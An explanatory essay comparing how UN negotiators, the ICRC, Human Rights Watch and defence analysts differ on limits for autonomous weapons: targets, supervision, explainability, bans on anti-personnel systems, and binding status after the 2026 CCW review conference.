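Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons accept many of the same limits. The UN expert group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would have states limit an autonomous weapon's types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements. It also calls for a responsible chain of command and for a human to assess legal obligations. Article 36 (2025), a campaign group that wants strict rules, endorsed nearly the same limits in an earlier draft. Deveraux and Work, who want American forces to be able to use such weapons, also accept limits on place, time and target. Both call for trained operators and for investigations when something goes wrong. A ship's gun that fires at missiles for a few minutes over closed waters, under a captain who approved its criteria, would meet nearly all of these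 conditions.

The ICRC, Work and Deveraux disagree about supervision after a system is activated. The ICRC wants supervision that allows timely intervention, Work treats supervision as optional, and Deveraux would let a commander drop it in an emergency. The disagreement matters little for Trophy, which fires before anyone could intervene, but a great deal for a drone swarm that stays in the air for an hour.

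Sources also disagree about how well people must understand the weapon. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks states to restore a deleted passage requiring effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Deveraux doubts that machine learning can always be made explainable and expects more reliance on audits after the event. Wood asks only whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission. Older point defences with fixed criteria could probably meet Human Rights Watch's standard, but a counter-drone gun with a trained image-recognition model might not.

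The two sides disagree most about weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a specific ban on them, and Human Rights Watch also wants one. American policy permits them after senior review, and Heller and Wood both think machines could attack people lawfully in some circumstances. A ban would not affect most point defences, but it would prohibit an automatic gun aimed at people crossing a base's fence.

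States have also not agreed whether any of these limits should be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported the UN draft as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). At the review conference in November, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.
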